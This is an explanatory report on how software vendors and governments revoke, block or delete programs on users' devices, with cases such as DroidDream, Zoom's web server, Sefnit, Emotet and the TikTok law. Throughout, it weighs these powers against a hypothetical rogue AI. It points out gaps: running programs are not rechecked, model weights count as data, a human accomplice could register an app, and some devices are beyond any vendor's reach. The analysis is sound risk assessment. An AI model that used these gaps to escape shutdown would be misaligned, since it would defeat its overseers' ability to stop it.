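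### Drivers and boot software on Windows

Microsoft's strictest revocations apply to software that runs beneath ordinary programs, including drivers, which let Windows operate hardware such as graphics cards. Many drivers run inside the kernel, where a malicious one can switch off security software or hide other programs. Windows therefore requires kernel drivers to carry a signature it trusts. Attackers have responded by installing genuine, signed drivers with known flaws and exploiting those flaws to get into the kernel.

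Microsoft maintains a blocklist of vulnerable drivers, which it has turned on by default since the 2022 version of Windows 11. Windows compares each driver with the list before loading it. An entry can identify one exact file, a range of versions, or every driver signed with a particular certificate. The list is stored on the PC, so the check works offline, but it can only block drivers that Microsoft had listed when the PC last updated its copy.

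In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that Windows 10 PCs had received no new entries to Microsoft's blocklist of vulnerable drivers since 2019, although Microsoft had told customers that Windows Update kept the list current. In the meantime, attackers had used vulnerable drivers that an up-to-date list would have stopped. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and fixed it.

Even an up-to-date list has gaps. Microsoft says it normally revises the list only once or twice a year, with major Windows releases, and sometimes holds back an entry because blocking the driver would break people's hardware or crash their PCs. A vulnerable driver may come from a reputable company and run on millions of machines.

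Windows also keeps a list of certificates that Microsoft no longer trusts. Microsoft began updating this list automatically in June 2012, shortly after researchers discovered Flame, spying malware that carried a forged Microsoft signature. PCs check for a new list about once a day, and use the last one they received if they can't reach Microsoft. Distrusting a certificate can stop a kernel driver, which needs a valid signature, but has much less effect on an ordinary Windows program, which can run without one.

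Secure Boot lets Microsoft and PC manufacturers revoke the software that starts a PC. The PC's firmware, which runs before Windows, holds a database of allowed certificates and individual programs and a forbidden database of those that Microsoft or the manufacturer has revoked. The firmware checks the bootloader against both and blocks it if it matches an entry in the forbidden database, even if it also matches one in the allowed database. This check doesn't need a network connection. New revocations arrive through Windows Update, which passes them to the firmware to add to the forbidden database, and they take effect when the PC restarts.

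Microsoft has been cautious about revoking boot software because a mistake can leave a PC unable to start. In January 2022 it fixed a flaw in the Windows bootloader but did not revoke the vulnerable versions. Criminals then sold malware called BlackLotus that included one of those versions. Even a fully updated PC would accept it because Microsoft's signature on it was still valid. Revoking every vulnerable bootloader at once would have stopped people's existing installation disks, recovery drives and older backups from working. In 2023 Microsoft let users choose whether to apply the revocation, and planned to enforce it in later stages.

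The forbidden database also has little room. In 2020, researchers disclosed a flaw called BootHole in a bootloader that most versions of Linux use. Revoking the affected programs took up about a third of the space a typical PC has for the database.

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, had expiry dates in June and October 2026, so the company created replacements in 2023. Recent PCs came with the new certificates. Older PCs had to get them through Windows Update, sometimes after a firmware update from the manufacturer, and PCs that Microsoft no longer supports were unlikely to receive them.

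A PC that missed the renewal still starts. Its allowed database still contains the 2011 certificates, and the firmware normally accepts a bootloader whose signing certificate has since expired. Windows also still receives its ordinary monthly updates.

The firmware accepts a revocation, which is an addition to its forbidden database, only if it is signed with one of the key exchange keys listed in the firmware. Microsoft's old key on that list dates from 2011, and the company signs new revocations with its 2023 replacement. A PC without the new key can't verify these revocations and rejects them. If someone finds a flaw in a bootloader next year, an attacker will be able to use that bootloader on this PC indefinitely. The PC also can't accept a new Windows bootloader signed with the 2023 certificate.

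Microsoft could not add its new key to every PC by itself. The firmware accepts a new key exchange key only if it is signed with the platform key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer. Microsoft therefore needed manufacturers to sign the replacement for their models, including some they had stopped selling years earlier. Owners can also turn Secure Boot off on most PCs, and the firmware then ignores both databases.

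### Programs that revocation does not stop

All these checks happen at a particular moment, such as when the owner installs or opens an app or when Windows loads a driver, so a program that has already passed generally keeps running. According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows can't block a vulnerable driver that is already running when a new blocklist arrives until the owner restarts the PC. Apple likewise describes its revocation tickets as a way to prevent apps from launching. An AI program on a desktop computer that nobody restarts could run for weeks after the vendor revoked it. To stop it sooner, the vendor would need a tool that acts on running programs, or would have to force a restart.

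Revocation is also weak where the device doesn't require a signature from a known developer. Windows runs unsigned programs, sometimes after a warning. Macs with Apple's own processors require a signature on every program compiled for them, but the Mac can create one itself without a certificate from Apple. If a person compiles a program this way from published source code, Apple has no certificate to revoke and can block only that exact copy. If Apple blocked it, the person could change a line and recompile it to get a program with a different hash.

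Many AI programs consist mostly of files that the operating system doesn't treat as programs. An open-weight model is mostly a very large file of numbers, which a separate program loads and uses in calculations. The operating system treats the file as data, like a photo or a spreadsheet, and doesn't check who signed it. The instructions that turn the model into an agent may be a short script run by a general tool such as the Python interpreter. A vendor could revoke the interpreter or the program that loads the model, but that would disable it for everyone else who uses it.

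Developer verification on Android has the same gap. Google checks who registered an app, but a legitimate app may let its users download and run any model they choose. An AI could also use an app that a human accomplice had registered under their own name. Google could then block new installations of that app, but the Verifier would not recheck copies already on phones.

Apple's signing rules give it the most control on the iPhone, but few phones have enough memory for the largest open-weight models. People mostly run those models on PCs and Macs, where owners can run programs that no vendor has approved.

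## How vendors remove malware already installed

Revocation leaves a harmful program on the device, so vendors remove it with malware scanners built into their systems: XProtect on Macs, Play Protect on certified Android devices, and Microsoft Defender on Windows. In most months Microsoft also sends out a separate program, the Malicious Software Removal Tool.

### From a sample to a deletion

Vendors start with a sample of the harmful code, often from an infected device. When XProtect finds malware, it may ask the owner to share a copy, according to Apple's *Understand how XProtect works*. Play Protect may ask to upload an app that Google has never examined, and owners can set it to send such apps automatically. Researchers and automated systems study the samples and write rules for recognizing the malware, according to text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a blog post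 by a Microsoft employee who works on Defender.

The narrowest kind of rule matches one known file by its hash, so a malware author can evade it by making any small change to the file. A broader rule matches a pattern, such as code that appears in every version of a program. Apple writes XProtect's rules this way, in a format called YARA, and says they can detect variants it has never seen. The number of these rules grew from about 195 to 328 during 2024, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *XProtect ascendant*.

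A scanner can also judge a program by what it does while it runs, such as opening files in places where malware often looks for secrets. This can expose malware that nobody has analyzed, but legitimate programs sometimes do the same things. Apple uses XProtect's behavioral engine to write better rules but doesn't let it block apps. On Google's Pixel phones, Play Protect looks for harmful behavior in real time, according to Chrome Unboxed. Defender has optional rules that block particular kinds of behavior.

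Apple sends new XProtect rules to Macs separately from system updates, and by default a Mac checks for them every day. XProtect compares an app with the rules when the owner first opens it, when the app's files change, and when the rules change. If it finds a match, it blocks the app, moves it to the Trash and alerts the owner. A companion program, XProtect Remediator, scans the Mac in the background at least once a day and removes malware that is already installed, without restarting the Mac.

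On this schedule, a Mac that is on and connected to the internet should receive a new rule within about a day and act on it soon afterwards. That is much faster than a full system update.

### Scanners on Android and Windows

Play Protect scans every app on a phone once a day, including apps from outside Google's store. To save data, the phone contacts Google during these scans only if an app looks suspicious. Play Protect can also detect well-known malware offline, and it runs a full scan when the connection returns.

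According to Google's *On-device protections*, Play Protect automatically removes the apps Google considers most harmful and usually notifies the owner afterwards. It disables less harmful apps, which stay on the phone with their data, and the owner can turn them back on. In other cases, it only sends a notification asking the owner to uninstall the app.

Google says Play Protect scans more than 350 billion apps a day, or over a hundred on each of Android's 3 billion active devices. In 2025 it found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the Play store.

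On Windows, Defender watches for malware continuously and receives new rules automatically. The Malicious Software Removal Tool targets only specific malware families that are widespread or especially damaging. It removes them and tries to reverse the changes they made. Microsoft usually releases a new version of the tool on the second Tuesday of the month, though it skipped January and March 2026. The June 2026 version added 13 entries to the list of malware the tool targets.

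Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool runs silently unless it finds malware, in which case Windows notifies an administrator at the next login. The tool also reports the malware's name and the result of the removal to Microsoft, without identifying the computer's owner. Microsoft warns that the tool may clean a computer only partly, cause some data loss, or need a restart to finish.

### What an owner can turn off

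Play Protect is on by default, but owners can turn it off in the Play Store app. They can also pause it until the next day, according to Android Authority's *Google is making Advanced Protection easier to live with* (2026). Google disables the off switch during phone calls because scammers were persuading victims to use it. Owners also can't turn Play Protect off while using Advanced Protection, an optional mode for people at higher risk of attack, according to Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android*. They can leave that mode at any time.

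Mac owners can block some deliveries of new XProtect rules. Apple sends the rules through both Software Update and its iCloud servers, which a Mac can use for this even if its owner hasn't signed in to iCloud. The Eclectic Light Company's *How XProtect is updated* (2026) describes a setting that turns off automatic delivery through Software Update, but apparently not through iCloud.

An administrator of a Windows PC can turn Defender off in the settings, but it turns back on after a while or at the next restart, according to Make Tech Easier's *How to Permanently Disable Microsoft Defender*. The Windows Club reports that newer versions of Windows 11 limit the ways to disable it permanently. Defender also turns itself off if the owner installs another compatible antivirus program. Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection* describes a safeguard that stops other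 programs from changing Defender's important settings but still lets the administrator change them. Owners can decline the monthly removal tool by rejecting its license terms.

These safeguards mainly stop malware and scammers from disabling a scanner against the owner's wishes. Like forced updates, they do little to stop a determined owner, who can usually allow a file in Defender or re-enable an app that Play Protect has disabled.

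### Google and DroidDream

In March 2011, Google remotely deleted apps infected with the DroidDream malware. Google learned of the apps on the evening of 1 March and removed them from its store within minutes, according to Cannings's *An Update on Android Market Security* (2011). By then people had downloaded about 50,000 copies of 21 apps, according to Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps* (2011). BetaNews' *Google removes Android malware so you don't have to* (2011) put the number of infected apps at 58.

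Cannings announced the deletion of the installed copies on Saturday 5 March. The malware had also exploited flaws in Android to give the attackers further access, so Google also installed a program called Android Market Security Tool March 2011 on the affected phones to undo what the malware had done. Owners didn't have to do anything. Google promised to email them within 72 hours and again within a day of the repair, and their phones showed a notification when the tool arrived.

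The tool repaired infected phones but did not fix the flaws themselves, so a similar app could attack the phones again. Android 2.2.2 and later versions were safe, but owners of phones running older versions depended on manufacturers and mobile operators for a fix. Cannings said only that Google was working with its partners to provide one. An HTC Legend owner commented under his post that their operator had abandoned the phone.

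### Apple and Zoom's hidden web server

In 2019 Apple used its removal tool against software from a legitimate company, a hidden web server that the videoconferencing app Zoom had installed on Macs. The server kept running after an owner deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app. The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh had revealed that it could let attackers hijack owners' webcams. The title of his post, listed in Scripting OS X's *Weekly News Summary for Admins* (2019), gave the number of webcams as more than four million.

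On 9 July, Zoom released an update that removed the server. Naked Security's *Apple quietly removes Zoom's hidden web server from Macs* explained that the update didn't protect people who failed to install it or had already deleted Zoom. Apple could still reach their Macs, and on 10 July it pushed out a new version of its Malware Removal Tool, the predecessor of XProtect Remediator, that deleted the server. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has pushed an update to MRT* (2019) described this as the first known use of the tool to remove a vulnerable product rather than malware. The same company's *How to check that your Mac is free of Zoom* (2019) reported that within about a week Apple pushed another version, which removed similar servers belonging to related products.

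Apple announced the removal through the news site TechCrunch and did not explain it directly to owners. Owners were told that they didn't need to do anything, but they couldn't easily confirm that the server was gone. According to an Apple document for IT departments, the tool deleted malware after the next restart. Some owners saw it run sooner, while others reported that it hadn't run and that the server was still there, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2019). These reports don't show how many Macs Apple missed. Apple is clearer about the timing of its present system, which it says removes malware as soon as the system receives the new information.

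The Eclectic Light Company supported the removal but expected the precedent to be controversial. Apple had decided, without asking owners, that their computers were safer without a particular program. Its existing technology needed only a rule describing the program, and Apple could write a similar rule for other software whose makers meant no harm.

### Microsoft and Sefnit

Sefnit was the malware behind a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners. Its operators made money from fake ad clicks and Bitcoin mining. Early versions redirected web searches, so victims noticed and sent samples to antivirus researchers. A new version in 2013 ran unseen in the background and escaped detection for a time, according to the *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues, 2014).

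In August 2013 the botnet's operators ordered infected computers to install Tor, a legitimate program that lets people use the internet anonymously by relaying their traffic through other users' computers. The operators used Tor to hide their commands to the botnet. Tor gained more than four million clients in just over two weeks.

Microsoft's security software could remove Sefnit, but at first it left running the copy of Tor that Sefnit had installed, which did not update itself. The Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald warned, in a post quoted by Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal*, that attackers might be able to infect millions of computers at once if someone later found a serious flaw in that version. After consulting Tor's developers, Microsoft wrote a rule to deal with the leftover copies. It added the rule to its security programs on 27 October 2013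 and to its monthly removal tool on 12 November.

Distorted reports of this circulated in January 2014. A typical headline, on the discussion site Slashdot, was *Microsoft Remotely Deleted Tor From Windows Machines To Stop Botnet*. CoinDesk's *Microsoft Destroys Bitcoin Mining Botnet Sefnit* and Ron's *Microsoft did not remotely uninstall Tor software from computers to halt botnet* (2014) now carry corrections.

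According to Batchelder and colleagues, Microsoft removed the Tor service that Sefnit had started. A service is a program that Windows runs in the background. Microsoft did not uninstall Tor, so the files Sefnit had installed stayed on the disk, but Windows no longer ran them as a service. People who had installed Tor themselves could keep using it. Microsoft could single out Sefnit's service because it had been set up in a recognizable way.

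Microsoft cleaned only about two million of the four million computers in two months, according to Help Net Security, and the other two million remained at risk. Many of those probably didn't run Microsoft's security software, and presumably hadn't run the monthly removal tool either, although Microsoft distributed it through Windows Update. Microsoft also published instructions for removing the service by hand, but these would help only owners who knew they had a problem.

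The campaign also led Microsoft to reclassify Browser Protector, a program that supposedly guarded against unwanted browser add-ons. Microsoft had known about it since 2011 and had seen no malicious behavior, but in 2013 researchers discovered that some versions secretly installed Sefnit. Microsoft wrote a rule, under the name Rotbrow, that covered these versions and others that someone could modify to do the same.

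Microsoft added Rotbrow to its removal tool in December 2013. The tool cleaned 17.8 of every 1,000 computers that ran it in the fourth quarter of that year, up from 5.6 in the third, the largest quarterly increase on record for the tool. Most of the increase came from Rotbrow. Many of these computers had had the program for months or years before Microsoft decided it was malware.

### False positives

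A false positive occurs when a scanner mistakes harmless software for malware. Many reportedly result from overly broad detection rules. Play Protect scans about 350 billion apps a day, so even if it were wrong about only one in a billion, it would misjudge 350 a day.

Some mistaken detections are mostly a nuisance. On the evening of 26 November 2025, Defender began raising false alarms about PowerShell and svchost, two Windows components. York University (2025) told its staff and students that affected computers showed repeated warnings and that webcams might not work. By 28 November, Microsoft had issued a corrected rule, which most computers should have received automatically.

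A more serious error followed on 30 April 2026. DigiCert, a company that issues certificates to software developers and websites, had revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, some of them connected to a malware campaign. Microsoft quickly added rules to Defender to protect its customers, but the rules also made Defender flag legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses these roots to check the certificates that DigiCert issues. Defender deleted the roots from some computers, according to *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026). Some organizations believed they were under attack and rebuilt entire systems.

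Notebookcheck reports that Defender had matched the hashes of two DigiCert root certificates. Exact matching therefore doesn't prevent mistaken removals if the list includes a legitimate item. Microsoft corrected the rules within days, and the update was supposed to restore the deleted certificates automatically, according to Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*.

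After an update on 13 January 2023, an optional Microsoft behavior rule began deleting harmless files, mostly the shortcuts that people click to open their programs. The rule was meant to stop macros, small programs inside Office documents, from using certain Windows functions. Microsoft soon released a corrected update, but it did not restore the deleted shortcuts.

Customers had to run a repair script that Microsoft published separately. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) reports that the script was on its fifth version ten days later and could recreate Start menu links for many of the affected programs, but not all. If the rule had only blocked the files instead of deleting them, the corrected update would probably have been enough.

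## Who can order a vendor to act

Apple and Google made their own decisions, without asking a court, when Apple removed Zoom's web server from Macs and Google deleted the DroidDream apps. Both relied on terms that owners accept when they set up a device or use a store. Governments can also press or order a vendor to act, but in the best-known cases they wanted an app removed from a store or access to someone's data, not the deletion of software from people's devices.

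### What the vendors' terms allow

Under the Play store terms in force until July 2026, Google could remove an app from a device over a critical security issue, a breach of its terms or a breach of the law (Google, 2024). It could also install an update regardless of the owner's settings if the update fixed a critical security flaw or prevented abuse. Someone who lost a paid app might get a refund, but could then claim nothing more. *Why Google's Android Market Kill Switch Is Good for Users* (Boulton, 2008) quoted a clause in Google's original terms that let it remove, "at its sole discretion", apps that broke its agreement with developers.

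Because the 2024 terms mention the law, Google already has the owner's agreement to delete an app if a government bans it, although the terms don't oblige Google to do so.

Windows owners agree to automatic updates "without any additional notice" under the license that Microsoft (2024) published in April. In the United States, they also have to take most disputes to arbitration, and they can't recover more than they paid for the software.

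Developers have little protection either. Google considers complaints, news reports and the developer's record, among other things, when deciding whether to keep an app in its store. Apple can revoke a developer's certificate without going to court. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* (2020) reports that in August 2020 the Mac developer Charlie Monroe found that his apps no longer opened because Apple had revoked his certificates without explanation. Monroe later said that Apple had apologized and blamed an automated process for wrongly flagging his account.

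Consumer law sets some limits, though usually only after a vendor has acted. In 2017 Apple admitted that iOS updates had slowed some older iPhones to stop worn batteries from causing sudden shutdowns. France's consumer protection authority fined Apple €25 million in 2020 for not telling owners, and the company agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action in the US.

In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the seller had no right to sell them. To settle a lawsuit, it promised not to delete books that US customers had bought without their consent, except in cases such as court orders and malware.

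### TikTok and ICEBlock

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law giving the Chinese company ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the US business of its video app TikTok. After that date, no company could "distribute, maintain, or update" the app in the US, according to the law as quoted in iDrop News' *The Great ByteDance Blockade*. The law therefore applied to Apple and Google as well as ByteDance.

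ByteDance did not sell in time, and Apple removed TikTok and other ByteDance apps from its US store. Apple told owners that copies already on their devices would stay there, according to a support page reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple blocks U.S. users from downloading ByteDance's Chinese apps* (2026). Owners could not update these copies or download them again after deleting them.

TikTok nevertheless stopped working on American phones late on 18 January. Fortune (2025) reported that TikTok itself had chosen to shut off its service, which the app needs to show videos. The company restored the service after about half a day, when President-elect Donald Trump promised a reprieve, but people still couldn't download the app from Apple, according to heise online's *TikTok blocking egg dance*. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February, after the Justice Department assured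 them that they would not face penalties.

Even a law passed by Congress and upheld by the Supreme Court left TikTok on the phones of everyone who already had it. The app stopped working only because it depended on ByteDance's servers. An open-weight model running on someone's own computer doesn't need its developer's servers, so a similar law would stop new downloads from the stores it covered but leave existing copies running.

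Apple removed ICEBlock in October 2025, although no comparable law required it to. The iPhone app let people anonymously report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", according to iDrop News' *Apple Removes ICEBlock App Amid DOJ Pressure*. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. In its message to the developer, Apple gave the reason as "objectionable content", AP (2025) reported.

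Google removed a similar app around the same time for breaking its policies, but said the Justice Department had not approached it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Apple and Google remove ICE tracking and oversight apps* (2025). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a vendor in this position is applying its own rules or anticipating what a government wants.

ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, accused Apple of "capitulating to an authoritarian regime", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*. In December 2025 he sued federal officials, arguing that their pressure on Apple had violated his right to free speech. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech but may not coerce it. A developer who relies on this rule has to prove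 coercion, and by then the app may have been out of the store for months or years.

### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone 5c that Syed Rizwan Farook's employer had issued to him. Farook and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino two months earlier. The FBI did not know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. It also imposed delays between guesses and required someone to type each one by hand. The order required Apple to supply software that would remove these obstacles, so that the FBI could try every possible code by computer.

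The FBI could not write the software itself, because the phone would have rejected it without Apple's signature. The judge allowed Apple to tie the software to this one phone by its unique identifier.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The Supreme Court had used the act in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialed from certain lines. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy a burden the order imposed, and whether the FBI could manage without the company's help.

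Apple refused to comply with the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that Congress had never authorized courts to make a company write software that weakened its own products. Apple also said that forcing it to write and sign code would violate its freedom of speech. The government replied that the order concerned one phone, whose owner had agreed to the search. Apple thought it was unrealistic to expect the demands to stop at one phone, since prosecutors elsewhere had many locked phones and would ask for the same help.

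No higher court settled the question. The FBI withdrew its request on 28 March, after an outside party showed it another way into the phone. A month earlier, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case, finding that the All Writs Act did not justify it.

A US court might therefore be able to make Apple sign special software for one phone in a criminal case, but this remains uncertain. An order to change every iPhone would be much harder to defend under the 1977 ruling, because nearly all the phones belong to people with no connection to a crime.

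### Britain's secret notices

British law gives the government a more explicit power over how companies design their services. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the ability to help with investigations. That help can include removing encryption that the company applies. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal the notice without permission. The police or intelligence agencies need separate authorization to obtain a particular person's data.

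Apple received a notice about iCloud, its online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to most iCloud data and can decrypt it in response to a lawful request. Its optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps those keys on the user's devices, so Apple can't read backups or photos. In February 2025, after news of the notice leaked, Apple withdrew the feature in the UK. It appears to have complied with the notice by doing so, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

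The first notice reportedly covered Apple users worldwide, and a court filing confirmed this, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. The US government objected, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The new order covered only UK users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

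Apple challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance complaints. The tribunal dismissed the case after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second case in July 2026. Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple any notice. According to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

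On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that officials had authorized the press briefings behind some of the news reports, and found that confirming the notice would tell hostile actors little they didn't already know. They agreed to keep the notice's contents secret for now. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

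A government spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Apple says it has never built a backdoor into its products and never will. Meanwhile, people in the UK can't turn on Advanced Data Protection, and those who already use it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts.

The case shows that one government's secret order can change the security available to a whole country's users. It also shows that a vendor can comply by withdrawing a feature instead of weakening it, which may not be what the government wanted.

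### Malware removed by police

Police have removed malware from large numbers of computers without using a vendor's update or revocation powers. They take over the servers that criminals use to control a botnet, then send the infected computers a command to disable or delete the malware.

In January 2021 police in several countries put their own file on captured servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine Emotet update. It cut them off from the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. Investigators had found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that Emotet seemed to have infected since April 2020, including more than 45,000 in the US, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

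The police file removed Emotet on 25 April. German police had waited three months to collect evidence and give owners time to clean their computers thoroughly. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that more than 50,000 infected systems were contacting police servers by then. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* gives a figure of roughly one million computers, which may be an estimate of the whole botnet. Neither source reports how many computers the police confirmed as clean.

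In the US, the FBI needs a warrant for an operation like this. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure lets one judge authorize searches of hacked computers in many districts at once. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine such warrants to delete PlugX, spying malware that hackers working for the Chinese government had put on Windows computers. The French security company Sekoia.io had found that the malware would obey a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it affected nothing else, then removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the US, according to the Justice Department.

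The computers' owners learned that the FBI had removed the malware only afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI gave them no advance warning because the hackers might have found out and changed the malware, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*.

The FBI has also changed the settings of devices without going through a captured server. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had sent commands to home and office routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence had used the routers to redirect people's internet traffic. The commands restored the normal settings and blocked the method the hackers had used to get in. Owners could reverse the changes by resetting the router.

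This approach works on computers that no longer receive updates from Microsoft, but it depends on how the criminals designed their malware. Computers in the Sality botnet, which dates from 2003, pass commands directly to one another, so there was no central server to capture. In 2026, the US and its partners diverted Sality's traffic and seized internet domains. They left owners to clean their own computers, with help from internet providers and security teams, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The police would have even fewer ways to interfere with a rogue AI that took no instructions from outside.

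### What European law still lets Apple block

The European Union has tried to reduce vendors' control over what people install. Its Digital Markets Act sets rules for very large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Under the act, Apple must let people in the EU install apps and app stores from other companies on their iPhones, and it has done so since March 2024. Japan has had similar rules since December 2025.

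The act leaves Apple some power over these apps. A gatekeeper may take measures to protect the device and operating system if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. Apple therefore notarizes every iPhone app that comes from an alternative store, using automated checks and a narrower human review than it uses for its own store. Apple also says it can stop an installed app from opening if it later finds that the app contains malware.

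Apple makes the initial decision about what counts as a risk, but the European Commission can investigate and fine it. In March 2024 Apple called the game company Epic untrustworthy and closed a developer account that Epic needed to open its own store in Europe. The Commission asked Apple for an explanation, and Apple restored the account within days.

Apple has also used notarization to block apps for reasons other than malware. In 2025 it withdrew its approval of iTorrent, a file-sharing app that Europeans could get from an alternative store, saying it had to comply with government sanctions rules. Developers who use alternative stores avoid many of Apple's content rules, but a government that can give Apple orders can still have their apps blocked.

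### Huawei and the reach of US law

Apple, Google and Microsoft are American companies, so the US government has more influence over their powers than any other government. In May 2019 it put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on a list of companies that American firms need a license to supply with certain technology. Google then stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's open-source code.

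The US gave Google a temporary license to keep supporting phones that Huawei had already launched, and extended it until August 2020. Without the license, millions of people, many of them in Europe, might have lost security updates because of a dispute between two governments. The Mate 30, launched in September 2019, came without the Play store or Google's other services. Huawei built its own app store and later its own operating system, HarmonyOS.

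US restrictions meant to weaken Huawei also ended Google's ability to scan, block or delete apps on the company's new phones. An American order to Google no longer affects those phones, and China's government is best placed to give Huawei orders. If a rogue AI ran on devices from both countries, no single government could order all the vendors to act.

An American vendor also has to obey the laws of other countries where it does business. In April 2024, Apple removed the messaging app WhatsApp and the social network Threads from its Chinese store after China's internet regulator ordered it to.

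### Protection and censorship

Central control lets a vendor protect people who would not have noticed the danger, as the DroidDream and Zoom removals did. If each owner had to approve every removal, many would ignore the request, and malware could trick others into refusing it. Boulton defended Google's kill switch on these grounds in 2008, just after the store opened.

Critics say a government can censor an app by pressuring the one company that controls its distribution. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app that recommended candidates in Russia's parliamentary election, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Allies of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader, had made the app. ICEBlock was available only for the iPhone, so when Apple removed it, users lost the only ordinary way to get it. Google's developer verification has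 revived the same dispute on Android.

Both sides have good evidence, but the best examples of protection involve deleting or disabling installed software, while the best-known examples of censorship involve removing apps from stores. This difference comes from what governments have asked for and what vendors have agreed to do. A vendor that can delete a malicious app can delete a political one the same way, and only law, public scrutiny and the vendor's own policies prevent it.

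Opening devices to other sources of software makes it harder to censor programs, but also harder to stop dangerous ones. A government could also reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a judge to approve each removal order and the vendor to publish it afterwards, though waiting for a judge's approval would delay removals in an emergency.

### Emergency orders for every device

None of the laws described above expressly lets a government order a vendor to change or delete software on every device the vendor can reach. The TikTok law prohibits distribution and updates. The All Writs Act has no clear limit, but the one famous dispute of this kind concerned a single phone and ended without a ruling. British notices can affect millions of people, but their purpose is to preserve access to data for investigations. Australia has a similar system, and its law forbids the government from using notices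 to introduce a "systemic weakness" into a product.

American emergency powers over software mostly cover the government's own computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives that civilian federal agencies must follow. In December 2020, after hackers tampered with SolarWinds' software updates, it ordered those agencies to disconnect or power down certain SolarWinds network management products, but private owners of the products did not have to comply.

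The EU's Cyber Resilience Act probably comes closest. From December 2027, national authorities will be able to require the manufacturer of a digital product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk to correct, withdraw or recall it. An authority could use this power to demand a security update for every affected device sold in its country. But the act deals with risks in the manufacturer's own product, so it would be a doubtful basis for ordering Microsoft to delete another developer's AI program. The act also says owners should have an easy way to opt out of automatic security updates.

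In an emergency, a government would therefore probably have to ask the vendor to act voluntarily, or persuade a court to read an older law very broadly. Asking could be much faster. Bondi said Apple removed ICEBlock the same day her department demanded it.

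## Devices that vendors cannot reach

A vendor that agrees to act can reach only devices that run its software and contact its servers. Some devices have never done either. Others once did, but the vendor no longer supports them, their owners have turned off updates, or malware controls the software that carries out the vendor's instructions.

### Android without Google

Google publishes Android's core code, and any manufacturer can build a product from it without Google's approval, as many makers of cheap TV boxes, tablets and projectors do. Their products aren't certified Android devices, so Google can't scan them, block apps on them or replace parts of their system. Google still writes security fixes for the open-source code, but these reach a device only if its manufacturer sends out an update. The makers of the cheapest boxes may never do so.

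Some uncertified devices do have an active vendor. Amazon, for example, built the operating system for its Fire tablets from Android's code and runs its own app store and update channel for them. There is no reliable public count of uncertified devices, but a single botnet infected more than ten million, so there must be at least that many.

Phones in mainland China are a much larger group. More than a billion people there go online by phone, and Google's store and services don't operate there. Android phones sold in China get their updates, apps and malware scans from the manufacturers, mainly Xiaomi, Oppo, vivo and Honor. Huawei's newest phones no longer run Android. Apple, which sells roughly one in six new phones in China, has the same technical control over iPhones there as elsewhere.

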